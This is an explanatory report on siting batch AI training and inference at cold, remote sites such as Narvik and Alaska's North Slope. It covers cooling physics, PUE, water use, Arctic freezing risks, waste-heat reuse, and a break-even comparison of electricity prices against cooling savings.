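# Remote and polar sites for batch AI computing: cooling, power, network links and seasonal sunlight

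## What is batch AI computing, and why put it in a cold, remote place?

Batch AI computing is AI work that an operator queues and runs without a user waiting for each answer. Training a new model is the largest example, and processing a file of stored requests overnight is a more everyday one. Because nobody is waiting, the computers do not need to be near the people who use the results. Companies have built data centres in the Nordic countries and Iceland partly for this reason, and politicians and start-ups in Alaska now want to attract the same business to places that are much harder to reach.

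### Where the electricity goes

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers, with equipment to supply them with power and remove their heat. AI data centres rely mostly on GPUs, a term used here for any AI accelerator chip. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the power losses between the grid and the chips. Wiring and transformers on the site lose 2–3% of the energy it imports. The battery-backed supply that bridges outages then loses 2–4% of the energy that passes through it, the power supplies in the racks lose 4–6%, and the voltage regulators beside the chips lose 8–12%. All of this lost energy becomes heat. Computers also do almost no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so, as Vernon writes in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, "every watt the servers consume becomes heat".

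AI equipment packs that heat into a small space. An ordinary rack of servers uses about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, while a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs uses more than 100 kilowatts on about half a square metre of floor. Mughees and colleagues give 190–230 kilowatts for a newer Nvidia rack. Air cannot carry heat away fast enough at such densities, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a water loop, which carries it outdoors.

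Climate matters at that last step. In a warm place, the water usually goes through a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves its heat into the outside air. Vernon estimates that the most efficient chillers move five units of heat for each unit of electricity, so 100 megawatts of servers need another 20 megawatts of chiller power under perfect conditions. Where the outside air is cold enough, the water can release its heat without a chiller.

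### The measures

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is an amount of electricity. A site that draws 1 MW all year uses 8,760 MWh. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,480 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which draws about 28.4 MW from the grid on average, or 249,185 MWh a year. At 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, then the average US price, that electricity costs $20.7 million a year.

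Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. In the same example, the computers use about 22.8 of the 28.4 MW, so the PUE is 1.25; a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The overhead's share of the total is 1 − 1/PUE, which Mughees and colleagues put at roughly 9–17% for a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2. A known flaw of the measure is that it counts fans inside the servers as computing equipment, so an operator who shifts work from the building's fans to the servers' fans improves the PUE without necessarily saving electricity.

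Free cooling means removing heat with outside air or cold water, without running a chiller. In Vernon's example, it would save up to 20 MW on 100 MW of servers. It rarely saves all the power used for cooling, because fans and pumps still run, and Vernon notes that fans can use more power than the chillers. Free cooling doesn't require an Arctic site. The University of Vermont's *Vermont Advanced Computing Center* cools its machines with outside air for much of the year and keeps chillers for the rest.

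Capacity factor is a power plant's actual output over a period as a share of what it would produce at full power for the whole period. A 100 MW wind farm that generates 350,400 MWh in a year has a capacity factor of 40%. Levelised cost of energy is the lifetime cost of a power system divided by the energy it delivers over that lifetime. Both are discounted to the present, so a dollar or a megawatt-hour ten years from now counts for less than one today. If the discounted costs are $60 million and the discounted output is 1 million MWh, the levelised cost is $60 per MWh, or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

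### Three kinds of AI work

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Some inference is live, with a user waiting, and some runs in batches. Training, live inference and batch inference have different needs.

| | Response time | Continuity | Data volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live inference | Seconds | Has to be available whenever users are | Small messages, flowing both ways all day |
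| Batch inference | Hours, usually up to 24 | Can stop between requests | Files of up to a few hundred megabytes per batch |
| Training | Days to months | Can stop at a saved checkpoint, but all the GPUs stop together | A large dataset in, a finished model out |

Mughees and colleagues describe live inference as a load that rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines, and whose requests the operator generally cannot defer.

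OpenAI's *Batch API* and Anthropic's *Batch processing* describe batch inference services that charge half price to customers who accept a wait of up to 24 hours. OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 requests or 200 megabytes in one batch, and Anthropic up to 100,000 requests or 256 megabytes, so a batch that reaches both limits averages only a few kilobytes per request. Most of Anthropic's batches finish within an hour. At both companies, unfinished requests expire after 24 hours, so a site that lost power for the winter could not hold them until power returned.

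Training keeps thousands of GPUs near full power for days or months; Meta used 16,000 H100s for its Llama 3 405B model. The GPUs work in lockstep and exchange results many times a minute, so a stall in one part of the cluster holds up the rest. Operators save checkpoints at intervals, which lets them stop a run and resume it later. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) counts this ability as a kind of flexibility that electricity markets do not yet reward properly. A training cluster can be far from its users, but its GPUs need to be close together. Patel and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that racks should stand within 30 metres of the cluster's network core. One big site therefore suits a large training run better than many small ones.

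### What can really wait

Four kinds of work make up most of what an operator could plausibly send to a remote site in 2026. Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In synthetic data generation, one model writes material to train another. Evaluation tests a model on thousands of questions. The newest kind is the overnight agent job, in which a model works through a many-step task while the user sleeps. Bashir and colleagues would add more routine jobs, such as transcribing video and summarising documents.

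Some batch jobs are harder to move to a remote site than they seem, because they need a working network connection while they run even though nobody is waiting for the answer. Agent jobs are the clearest case. Anthropic, for example, lets batched requests search the web, fetch pages and call outside services. A site that could exchange files only once a day could summarise documents it already held, but it couldn't run jobs that depend on live web access.

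Even a chatbot can run far from its users, because distance adds little to the time they wait for an answer. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 km from Texas to New York, while a model needs about 10 seconds to write a thousand words. But the chatbot's computers can't switch off on a windless evening, because users still expect answers then.

Training can be urgent. The scheduling system in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) sorts jobs into tiers of flexibility. Critical jobs keep their guaranteed performance, while background training and batch inference slow down or wait when the grid is short of power. A company racing to finish its next flagship model might well put that run in the critical tier. Bashir and colleagues put the cost of delaying such a run two orders of magnitude above what grids traditionally pay customers to cut their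 demand.

Existing data centres can also run batch work. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) examines data centres that run live inference and queued batch jobs on the same GPUs, and finds that the queued jobs can fill the gaps when live demand dips. This probably helps explain the half-price offers. A remote site built only for batch work would have to compete with spare time on GPUs already bought for other purposes.

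### The case for going remote

Supporters of remote sites argue that cold air is free, local energy is cheap or has no other buyer, land is plentiful, and delay does not matter. The governor of Alaska made the first three arguments in letters to the heads of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Meta and other companies (Dunleavy, 2024).

Dunleavy promised that Alaska's climate "significantly reduces the need for artificial cooling systems". STAK Energy wants to build on the North Slope, the state's Arctic oil and gas region. *A huge data center could rise on Alaska's North Slope* (Herz, 2026) reports that the company cites an average annual temperature of 12°F (−11°C) there and expects air cooling to cut water use by 90% or more against industry norms. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (National Academies, 2025) records a 2024 workshop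 at which Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft listed a cool climate among the needs of a large training site, along with plentiful water, grid capacity and little competition for resources. But Peter de Bock of the US Department of Energy called cooling a solvable problem, and pointed out that warmer places tend to have more wind and solar power, which keeps their energy prices low.

The energy claim has two parts. The first is that power would be cheap. *Alaska Pushes for Data Center Investment* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports Dunleavy's figure of about five cents per kilowatt-hour for industrial users, which depends on a gas pipeline that the state has yet to build. The second is that data centres could use stranded energy, which cannot reach a buyer because no large enough power line or pipeline connects the two. Companies on Alaska's North Slope, for example, have historically sold their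 oil but had almost no way to sell their gas. *How Alaska can Use our Energy Advantage* (Begich, 2026) proposes that data centres use such energy on a "grid of one", a private power system with no link to the public grid. Begich, who represents Alaska in the US Congress, has introduced a bill to allow this.

Promoters of a large project near Narvik, in northern Norway, make a similar argument about hydropower. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is teaming up with Nscale and Aker*, they reason that power there sells well below the European average because local demand is low and transmission lines out of the region are limited. But each new data centre adds to local demand and reduces that surplus. In April 2026, according to The Arctic Institute, the Norwegian grid company Statnett stopped taking reservations for grid capacity in the north after a surge in industrial demand.

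Dunleavy offered contiguous plots of thousands of acres in Alaska, a state of 736,000 people, but space is a small part of the cost of a GPU cluster. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that capital costs make up 80% of the cost of owning GPUs, and that extra floor space adds only 2–3% to the total for a cluster. The lack of neighbours may matter more than the space. Antony Scott, a former petroleum analyst for the state, told Herz that a North Slope site with its own power avoids the anger over household electricity bills that data centres have met elsewhere.

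As for delay, Patel and colleagues wrote that companies can put training clusters "essentially anywhere in the world that makes economic sense", subject to rules on where data may be held. At the National Academies workshop, Bianchini cautioned against focusing on training because he expected its infrastructure to end up substantially smaller than that for inference. He and de Bock thought inference data centres were unlikely to be very far from their customers. Andrew Chien of the University of Chicago replied in effect that customers now accept longer waits than they used to, so some inference can also be done farther away.

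### Four kinds of remote place

Remote sites differ more in their power supply than in their temperature. Narvik's coast is far milder than the North Slope, but outside air can cool servers at either for most of the year. The two places get their electricity from entirely different systems.

The first type is a northern region on a strong hydropower grid, such as Narvik and most of the Nordic and Icelandic sites. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* set out a plan for 230 MW in Narvik, citing hydropower, low-cost energy, a cool climate and an established industrial base. *The AI Boom's Arctic Outpost* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the British start-up Nscale was building the complex for Microsoft, with OpenAI as Microsoft's customer. A developer at such a site buys power from an existing grid and shares that grid with its other users.

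A developer at an Arctic gas field also has to build the power station. STAK Energy's *Application for Lease* (2025) describes about 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) of gas generation on a gravel pad 26 road miles south of Deadhorse, with diesel generators as backup. One or more new pipelines would bring the gas from fields 25 to 90 miles away, or from prospects closer to the pad.

Many villages in Alaska and northern Canada run on microgrids, small power systems that can work without a larger grid, and burn diesel that arrives by barge or plane. Greensparc (2026), a company that builds small data centres for microgrids, told Alaskan legislators that many of the state's 200-odd remote communities pay high energy costs yet often have surplus hydro, wind or geothermal power. This can happen if the surplus comes at some hours or seasons and expensive fuel covers the others. Greensparc advertises a unit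 of 256 GPUs in 530 square feet. If each GPU drew 1,389 watts, the figure Patel and colleagues use for an H100 and its share of the other equipment, the unit would need about a third of a megawatt, which is tiny for an AI data centre but a large new load for a village.

Antarctica has no towns, public grid or electricity market. Its research stations generate their own power, mostly from fuel brought in by ship, aircraft or tractor convoy, and some add wind turbines or solar panels. Any computer there shares that supply with the station's heating.

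## How much energy does a cold climate save?

A cold climate saves electricity mainly by making chillers unnecessary. This saving shrinks as computers accept warmer cooling water, and hardware makers keep raising the temperature limit. Nvidia's newest AI servers accept liquid at 45 °C, and at that temperature outside air can do almost all the cooling on about three-quarters of the world's land. Cold sites still have a smaller advantage that PUE does not measure, because chips use less power when they run cooler.

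### From the chip to the outside air

According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, a mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, an antifreeze, cools the company's newest servers, called Rubin. It enters the plates on the chips at up to 45 °C and leaves at roughly 55 °C. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* calls for at least 1.5 litres of coolant a minute for each kilowatt, so a 330-kilowatt rack, the largest in the design, needs about 500 litres a minute. A heat exchanger then passes the heat to the water loop that runs outdoors.

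Heat flows by itself only from something warmer to something cooler. If the cooling water has to return to the racks at 20 °C and the air outside is at 30 °C, a chiller must cool the water. If the water can return at 45 °C, the same air is cool enough, even allowing for the temperature lost across each heat exchanger. Cold weather and a high limit on water temperature can therefore each remove the need for a chiller, so a site that already has one of these advantages gains less from the other.

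Liquid-cooled sites use two main kinds of outdoor cooling equipment. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans that blow air across finned tubes, and it can't cool the liquid below the air temperature. An evaporative cooler also sprays water over the tubes. Evaporation absorbs heat, so it can cool the liquid further on a hot day, especially in dry air, but it uses water and its spray pumps need power.

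In an air-cooled data centre, the chips heat the air in the room, and a water loop cools it. Air carries heat poorly, so operators usually supply it at about 25 °C, which is hard to do in a warm climate without a chiller.

### Fifty-seven cities

Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modelled all three systems with a typical year's weather from 57 cities in 19 climate zones. They varied the temperature of the water entering the racks from 20 °C to 50 °C and counted the hours of free cooling, when outdoor equipment could do the cooling without a chiller. For each system, they looked for the lowest inlet temperature that allows free cooling for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone, so that the chiller runs for at most 44 hours a year.

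| System | Typical inlet temperature | Inlet temperature for nearly year-round free cooling in every zone | Cooling energy compared with air cooling, at typical temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air cooling | 25 °C (air) | 41 °C (air) | – |
| Evaporative liquid cooling | 30 °C (water) | 33 °C (water) | 33–56% less |
| Dry liquid cooling | 30 °C (water) | 49 °C (water) | 25–50% less |

The air-cooling threshold comes from the group's earlier work. The two liquid-cooling thresholds are averages for each climate zone, so the researchers checked them city by city. They held in all 57 cities except Abu Dhabi, which needed warmer water, at 34 °C for evaporative cooling and 50 °C for dry cooling.

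The 589 modelled cases combine 19 zones with 31 inlet temperatures. PUE ranged from 1.071 to 1.191 for dry cooling (median 1.075) and from 1.074 to 1.182 for evaporative cooling (median 1.083). About 0.02 of each figure is for power supplies, wiring and lighting, so dry cooling for 100 MW of computing uses about 5 to 17 MW. The high figures come from cases with cool inlet water in hot climates, where chillers run for much of the year.

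Dry cooling had the lower PUE in 75.6% of the cases, which is surprising because it doesn't use evaporation. The researchers explain that a dry cooler uses very little power in mild weather because fan power falls steeply as fans slow down, whereas they assumed that an evaporative cooler's spray pumps run at full power whenever it is above freezing. They call this assumption common but conservative. Switching the pumps off when they were not needed would narrow the gap.

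Once a site is cold enough to keep the chillers off all year, even colder air saves almost no additional cooling energy in the model, because the pumps still have to run and the fans are already turning slowly. Judged on cooling power alone, the North Slope, with an average temperature of −11 °C, would have little advantage over a much milder place such as Narvik, where a developer could also use seawater for cooling.

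The remaining cooling load is likely to shrink everywhere. The study estimates that emerging cold-plate designs could lower the total PUE to 1.03–1.04 when free cooling runs all year, with cooling using only 1–2% as much power as the computing.

### Water at 45 °C

Zhang and colleagues found that a dry-cooled site with 45 °C inlet water would get at least 99.5% free cooling on 77.2% of the world's land area. With 40 °C water, the share is 71.0%. Data centres in most places could therefore run without chillers for all but a few dozen hours a year, if their hardware tolerates water that warm.

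New hardware can run on warm coolant. Nvidia's current planning guidance for Blackwell and Vera Rubin sites is to design from the start for liquid supplied to the rack at 45 °C. Zhang and colleagues also mention a Frore Systems cooling product that reportedly works with 53 °C coolant, which is above their threshold for every climate they modelled.

Nvidia's documents differ on how much climate still matters. In *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, Ali Heydari, the company's director of data centre cooling, says a site might need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year" in some climates. According to Nvidia's more cautious planning guidance, a cool location such as Ireland should need supplementary cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while a site in Arizona may need it for much of the year, and full mechanical cooling in the hottest weather. The guidance seems the better basis for a cost estimate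 because its readers have to decide how many chillers to buy.

Nvidia's reference design still includes chillers for a second, cooler water loop. This loop supplies air handlers, which cool the data halls, the rooms where people work, and the air-cooled equipment that a large site needs alongside its fanless Rubin servers. In a cold climate, outside air could probably cool this loop too for most of the year, so a northern site might save on chillers that a warm site would have to buy.

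Cooling without a chiller can work even in very hot weather. Researchers at UC Davis modelled a small modular data centre in which one liquid loop runs from the servers straight to a dry cooler. With outside air at 40 °C, the pumps and fans needed as little as 2.1% of the power used for computing, compared with 20% for Vernon's ideal chiller. The modelled design was optimised, so a working site would probably use more.

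Where the power supply is fixed, an operator can use the energy saved on cooling to run more computers. A site with a 100 MW supply has 84 MW for its computers at a PUE of 1.191 and 93 MW at a PUE of 1.071, enough to run 11% more GPUs. The extra capacity matters to a developer who must also build the power station, but raising the inlet temperature at a warm site gives much of the same benefit.

### Cooler chips use less power

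Cooling chips with warmer water makes them waste more power for the same work. A transistor leaks a small current even when it is switched off, and this leakage grows with temperature. *Heat* (2025), a paper on computing in satellites, gives the leakage current as proportional to T²e^(−b/T), where T is the absolute temperature and b is a constant.

Zhang and colleagues took the size of the effect from an experiment by Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), which ran a machine learning training job on a GPU server with cold plates, with coolant entering at 24 °C, 39 °C and 47 °C. The server's power rose roughly linearly, by about 0.28% per degree, so going from 20 °C to 45 °C would add about 7% to its electricity use. The experiment tested only one server at three temperatures, so the figure may not carry over to other hardware, but older evidence is similar. *Optimizing performance per watt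 on GPUs in High Performance Computing* (2014) reports that electronics drew 7% more power, give or take 1%, as the coolant went from 30 °C to 60 °C, or about 0.23% per degree.

Leakage hardly changes PUE, because it raises both the servers' electricity use and the site's total. PUE can even improve, despite the extra electricity use, if the warmer water also saves some cooling power.

The inlet temperature that uses the least total electricity is therefore lower than the one with the best PUE, and it depends on the climate. For evaporative cooling, Zhang and colleagues put it at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. A higher inlet temperature in a warm climate saves more chiller power than the servers lose to extra leakage, but in a cool climate the chillers are mostly off already, so warming the water only raises the servers' power use.

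The table uses the study's figures to estimate roughly how much energy a cold site saves. It assumes that the servers draw 100 MW when cooled with 20 °C water, and that the cold site can supply this water all year without a chiller. For each free-cooled site, the table uses the study's median PUE for that type of cooling. For the site with chillers, it uses the highest modelled PUE.

| Site | Inlet water | Server power | PUE | Total power |
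|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold climate, dry cooling | 20 °C | 100.0 MW | 1.075 | 107.5 MW |
| Hot climate, evaporative cooling | 33 °C | 103.6 MW | 1.083 | 112.2 MW |
| Hot climate, dry cooling | 45 °C | 107.0 MW | 1.075 | 115.0 MW |
| Hot climate, dry cooling with chillers | 20 °C | 100.0 MW | 1.191 | 119.1 MW |

The cold site uses 10% less electricity than the hot site with chillers. But an operator in a hot climate who has new hardware would choose one of the other two arrangements, and the cold site saves only about 4% or 7% compared with those. The cold site and the hot, dry-cooled site have the same PUE, although the cold site uses 7.5 MW less. Real figures would vary by location, because a northern site has some summer days too warm for 20 °C water, and the hottest places would need a chiller for some hours even with 45 °C water. A slightly higher electricity price could cancel a saving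 of this size.

Much of this saving is also available outside the Arctic. San Francisco's best inlet temperature is only one degree above the lowest temperature the researchers tested, so a cool coast far from the poles loses very little energy to leakage.

Warm water could also delay a whole training cluster, because GPUs slow down when they get too hot. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), a review, warns that warmer inlet water can cause such delays and that they often cancel the energy saved on cooling. The warning concerns data centres with water at only 18–25 °C, so it may not apply to hardware built for 45 °C. Nvidia says Rubin chips keep their full performance with 45 °C coolant because the cold plates hold them within their tested limits. That claim covers only speed, and Zhang and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether Rubin's power use also stays constant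 in water that warm. If it does, the leakage penalty would disappear and the cold site would lose most of its remaining advantage.

### What operators measure

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes the average PUE of its working data centres in each region, and these figures show a wider gap between cold and hot places than the model does. The water column gives litres used per kilowatt-hour of computing.

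| Location | PUE | Period | Water (L/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Stockholm | 1.09 | 2025 | 0.02 |
| AWS, Jakarta | 1.29 | 2025 | 2.85 |
| AWS, Singapore | 1.30 | 2025 | 1.57 |
| Google, Hamina (Finland) | 1.09 | Early 2024 | – |
| Google, Omaha (Nebraska) | 1.05 | Latest published | – |
| Google, Singapore (two sites) | 1.12 and 1.14 | Latest published | – |
| Google, Mesa (Arizona) | 1.22 | Latest published, one quarter | – |

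AWS needs 16% less electricity in Stockholm than in Singapore for the same amount of computing, based on the Singapore figure in AWS's *Singapore Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026). The saving is nearly the same relative to Jakarta, using the figure from another AWS fact sheet (2026). These averages cover ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Much of that equipment presumably still uses air cooling, and a cold climate saves more energy when equipment is air-cooled. The averages are therefore a better guide to past savings in the Nordic countries than to what a new site full of Rubin servers would save.

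The effect is much smaller in Google's figures. *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists PUEs of 1.12 and 1.14 for Google's two Singapore sites, and an older table in Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* lists 1.09 for Hamina, Finland. The Singapore sites therefore use about 3–4% more total electricity than Hamina for the same computing load. Omaha has a lower PUE than Hamina despite its hot summers, and in Singapore, AWS's overhead is more than twice Google's. A data center's design and operation can evidently matter more than the weather.

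Google reports a PUE of 1.09 for its whole fleet in 2025, with 83% less overhead than the industry average, which implies an average PUE of about 1.5. An operator would save more energy by moving from an average building to a very good one in the same town than by moving from a very good building in Singapore to an equally good one in Finland.

Mesa is the most relevant hot-climate site because it is a large AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Google Mesa* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment draws 183 MW. At a PUE of 1.22, overhead is about 40 MW, compared with 16 MW at Google's fleet-average PUE. But the 1.22 covers only one quarter, and could reflect a hot season or a campus that was still filling up. Mesa has no twelve-month figure yet, because Google publishes one only for campuses with at least a year of data.

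Server design also affects such comparisons. *Cooling Matters* (2025) ran the same AI jobs on two sets of H100 servers, one liquid-cooled and one air-cooled. The liquid-cooled servers used less power and finished training 1.34% sooner on average. Part of the power saving came from having no internal fans. Because PUE counts the fans' electricity as computing energy, removing them can raise a site's PUE even as its total electricity use falls.

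### Water

Evaporative coolers use water to reduce the power that chillers need. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the coolers use between 0.38 and 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, with a median of 1.21. At the median, 100 MW of computing would need about 1.1 billion litres a year. Water use is highest in hot, dry places, where water evaporates fastest, and lower in cooler places, where more of the heat passes directly into the air.

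Water use depends heavily on when the operator runs the spray. The median of 1.21 litres assumes that the spray runs whenever the air is above about 1 °C. If the operator waits until the air reaches 20 °C, the median falls to 0.37 litres, and at 30 °C it is close to zero. An operator in a temperate climate could therefore save most of the water by running the spray only on hot days.

Dry coolers use no water in any climate. Nvidia estimates that replacing cooling towers with dry coolers saves about 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt per year in climates where the site needs no chillers. This is roughly 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to the median in the model. STAK Energy's promise of a 90% cut in water use on the North Slope is believable, but a developer with dry coolers could make the same promise in most of the world. The cold climate reduces the electricity that dry cooling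 needs on the hottest days.

### When the air is too cold or too dry

Freezing is the most obvious danger. Zhang and colleagues assume that an evaporative cooler turns off its spray at or below 0 °C, as operators normally do to prevent ice. On the North Slope the spray would be off for most of the year, so there would be little reason to buy such a cooler.

Dry coolers can freeze as well, because water runs through tubes exposed to the wind. While the computers are working, their heat keeps the loop warm, and the operator can slow the fans or send some of the water around the cooler. If the computers stop, water standing in the outdoor coil can soon freeze in an Arctic winter and burst the tubes. A mixture with 25% propylene glycol, like the one in Nvidia's racks, begins to freeze at about −10 °C, so an outdoor loop in the Arctic needs more glycol. This makes the liquid thicker and less able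 to carry heat, so it needs more pumping.

Power cuts are more serious in a cold climate than in a mild one because water in outdoor equipment can freeze. In Nvidia's reference design, the cooling plant for the GPUs has no battery supply, so during an outage it relies on the cold stored in its water until the backup generators start. An Arctic operator would also need enough backup power to protect the outdoor equipment, or a way to drain the pipes quickly.

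Condensation limits how cold the coolant can usefully be. Water vapour condenses on any surface colder than the dew point of the surrounding air, so very cold pipes in a heated room would drip onto the electronics. An operator therefore cannot simply send −11 °C liquid to the chips to reduce their leakage current further. Condensation also forms on a cold replacement server that staff bring in from an unheated store, so they have to let it warm up before unpacking it.

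Air at −11 °C holds so little moisture that heating it to 25 °C leaves its relative humidity at about 8% at most. Static charge builds up easily in air this dry, and a spark can destroy a chip. A data centre that draws outside air through its servers therefore has to add moisture or mix in air that has already been through the building. Liquid cooling avoids most of the problem because the outside air only touches the outdoor coolers.

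Air is thinner at high sites such as the South Pole, about 2,800 metres above sea level. Each cubic metre carries less heat, so fans have to move more air or the coolers have to be larger. Extreme cold partly makes up for this because cold air is denser and takes up more heat before it gets as warm as the water it is cooling.

### Selling the heat

In a cold place, a data centre's waste heat may be useful to others. HPE's *Liquid cooling* (2024) describes two data centre companies' plans to reuse it. Green Mountain, in Norway, intended to send warm water to Hima, a land-based trout farm with a target of about 8,000 tons of fish a year. QScale, in Quebec, hoped to heat greenhouses covering nearly 100 football fields.

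Both plans depend on a large customer close by, because warm water loses heat as it travels and insulated pipe is expensive to lay. STAK Energy's proposed site on the North Slope would produce far more heat than the few buildings in the area could use. Villages and Antarctic stations are better suited to using the heat, because their buildings stand close together and need heating for most of the year. A small group of GPUs could replace some of the fuel they burn for heating.

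An operator that sells its waste heat needs warmer coolant than one that only wants to save electricity. Coolant that enters at 20 °C and warms by 10 °C leaves at 30 °C, which is warm enough for fish farming but too cool for ordinary radiators without a heat pump. Coolant that leaves at 55 °C can heat a building directly. Running the chips hot enough for this would increase server power at a cold site by about 7%, but the extra electricity also becomes heat, so an operator with a buyer can recover part of its cost.

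## How much dearer may remote power be before the cooling saving is gone?

A cold site loses its entire saving on cooling if its electricity costs about 11% more than a modern data centre pays in a hot climate, or about a third more than an old-style one pays. Industrial customers in Alaska pay roughly three times what a large factory pays in much of the rest of the United States, and power costs even more in villages that run on diesel generators.

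### The break-even rule

A data centre's electricity bill is the price of power, times the energy its computers use, times its PUE. If two sites run the same computers, the computing energy is the same on both sides and drops out. The cold site then has the lower bill only if:

cold site's price ÷ reference price < reference site's PUE ÷ cold site's PUE

The price here has to be the full delivered one, including grid fees and standing charges.

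In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the PUE of dry-cooled sites ranged from 1.071 to 1.191. The ratio of the two is 1.112, so power at the best site can cost about 11% more per kilowatt-hour than at the worst before the cooling saving is gone. An old-style hot site might have a PUE of 1.4, and power at a cold site with a PUE of 1.05 could then cost 33% more than at the hot site.

Converting these percentages into cents requires a reference price. Brubaker & Associates (2025), an energy consultancy, compared what about 30 US utilities would charge a large factory in October 2025 and found an average of 6.77 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its *July 2025 Survey of Electricity Cost for an Industrial Customer* (2025) specifies a 50 MW customer whose average use is 90% of its peak, which is a fair description of a data centre.

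| Reference site | Cold site | Highest price ratio | Highest price at the cold site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot climate with chillers, PUE 1.191 | PUE 1.071 | 1.11 | 7.5 cents |
| Old-style hot site, PUE 1.4 | PUE 1.05 | 1.33 | 9.0 cents |
| Hot climate, 45 °C water, 115.0 MW in total | 107.5 MW in total | 1.07 | 7.2 cents |

The last row compares total power instead of PUE, because PUE leaves out the extra electricity that chips waste when they run warm. This is probably the fairest comparison for new hardware, and by this measure a power price less than half a cent higher at the cold site would cancel its cooling saving.

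The most a cold site can pay for power depends heavily on the price at the site it is compared with. Entergy Texas would charge Brubaker's factory 5.0 cents, so under the 11% rule a cold site competing with a site in Entergy Texas's territory could pay at most 5.6 cents.

No site's PUE can fall below 1.0, so the break-even price ratio cannot exceed the reference site's PUE. Even against a building with a PUE of 1.5, roughly the industry average, free cooling cannot offset power that costs twice as much. The same floor can be used to check developers' claims. Asmus, Holdmann and Gudleifsson (2025) report in *Can data centers lower Alaska's high energy costs?* that Far North Digital, which proposed a data centre at Prudhoe Bay on the North Slope, claimed that cold air and water would cut energy consumption by 40–60%. A 40% cut requires a reference site with a PUE of at least 1.67, and a 60%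 cut requires at least 2.5. Arctida's *The Arctic Is Becoming a Hot Spot for Data Centers* (2025) puts cooling at 30–55% of a data centre's electricity, which implies a PUE of at least 1.4 to 2.2. Some old buildings are that inefficient, but nobody would build one for new GPUs.

### Power prices on connected grids

Sites in the Nordic north pass this test with little need for the cooling saving, because power there is already cheap. Narvik's promoters point out that surplus hydropower keeps prices in northern Norway well below the European average, and northern Sweden is similar. Iceland has no power cable to any other country, so its hydroelectric and geothermal plants can sell only to customers on the island. Large users in these places often buy under long-term private contracts, so the price a particular data centre pays is seldom public.

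European industry generally pays more for power than American industry does, so a price "well below the European average" isn't necessarily below 6.77 US cents. Narvik can therefore compete on power price much more easily with Frankfurt than with Texas.

Electricity in Alaska costs far too much for the cooling saving to offset. Industrial customers there paid an average of 20.81 cents per kilowatt-hour in February 2026, according to YCharts' *Alaska Electric Utility Industrial Retail Price* (2026), which republishes federal data. That is 3.1 times the reference price, far above the limit of 1.11 times. For 100 MW of computing, a hot site at the reference price would spend about $71 million a year on electricity. A cold site at the Alaskan price would use 10% less energy but spend $195 million.

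Local rates vary widely around the state average. The table's figures for Juneau, Anchorage and Fairbanks come from the Regulatory Commission of Alaska's *Comparison of FY2025 and FY2026 PCE Base Rate Calculations*, and those for Nome and Kotzebue come from the *Alaska Cost of Energy Comparison*. All are retail rates before any subsidy, so they are higher than a large customer would normally negotiate.

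| Place | Main source of power | Cents per kWh | Multiple of 6.77 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juneau | Hydropower | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Anchorage (Chugach Electric) | Natural gas | 21.2 | 3.1 |
| Fairbanks (Golden Valley) | Coal, oil and gas | 30.3 | 4.5 |
| Nome | Diesel | 43 | 6.4 |
| Kotzebue | Diesel | 52 | 7.7 |

Anchorage and Fairbanks are on the Railbelt, the connected grid that carries about three-quarters of Alaska's electricity. A data centre there wouldn't pay for the low-voltage lines that serve homes, but it would pay for fuel. The *Comparison* lists gas from Cook Inlet, near Anchorage, at $9.09 per thousand cubic feet and imported liquefied natural gas (LNG) at $12.40 to $15.50. An efficient gas plant burns roughly seven thousand cubic feet per megawatt-hour, so fuel alone would cost about 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour with local gas and 8.7 to 10.9 cents with LNG. Even without the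 cost of power stations and lines, LNG would exceed the 7.5-cent limit.

New demand would probably need the LNG, because the supply of Cook Inlet gas, which generates about 80% of the Railbelt's electricity, is shrinking. Hasquet, of Chugach Electric, told ArcaMax that the utility has spare generators but no gas for a large data centre, and its main supply contract ends in 2028. The grid is also small, with a peak load of about 750 MW according to the Alaska Center's *Data Centers Whitepaper* (2026). Even a 100 MW site, the smallest that the group counts as hyperscale, would add 13% to that peak.

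When gas or coal plants cannot keep up, the Railbelt burns oil. Golden Valley, the Fairbanks cooperative, bought large amounts of diesel to get through a record-cold winter and raised its rates for six months to pay for it. It did not cut them until the end of November 2026 (Ellis, 2026, *GVEA cuts rates after paying off 'soaring' cost of diesel*). A data centre running at full load all winter would add to demand when supply is already short.

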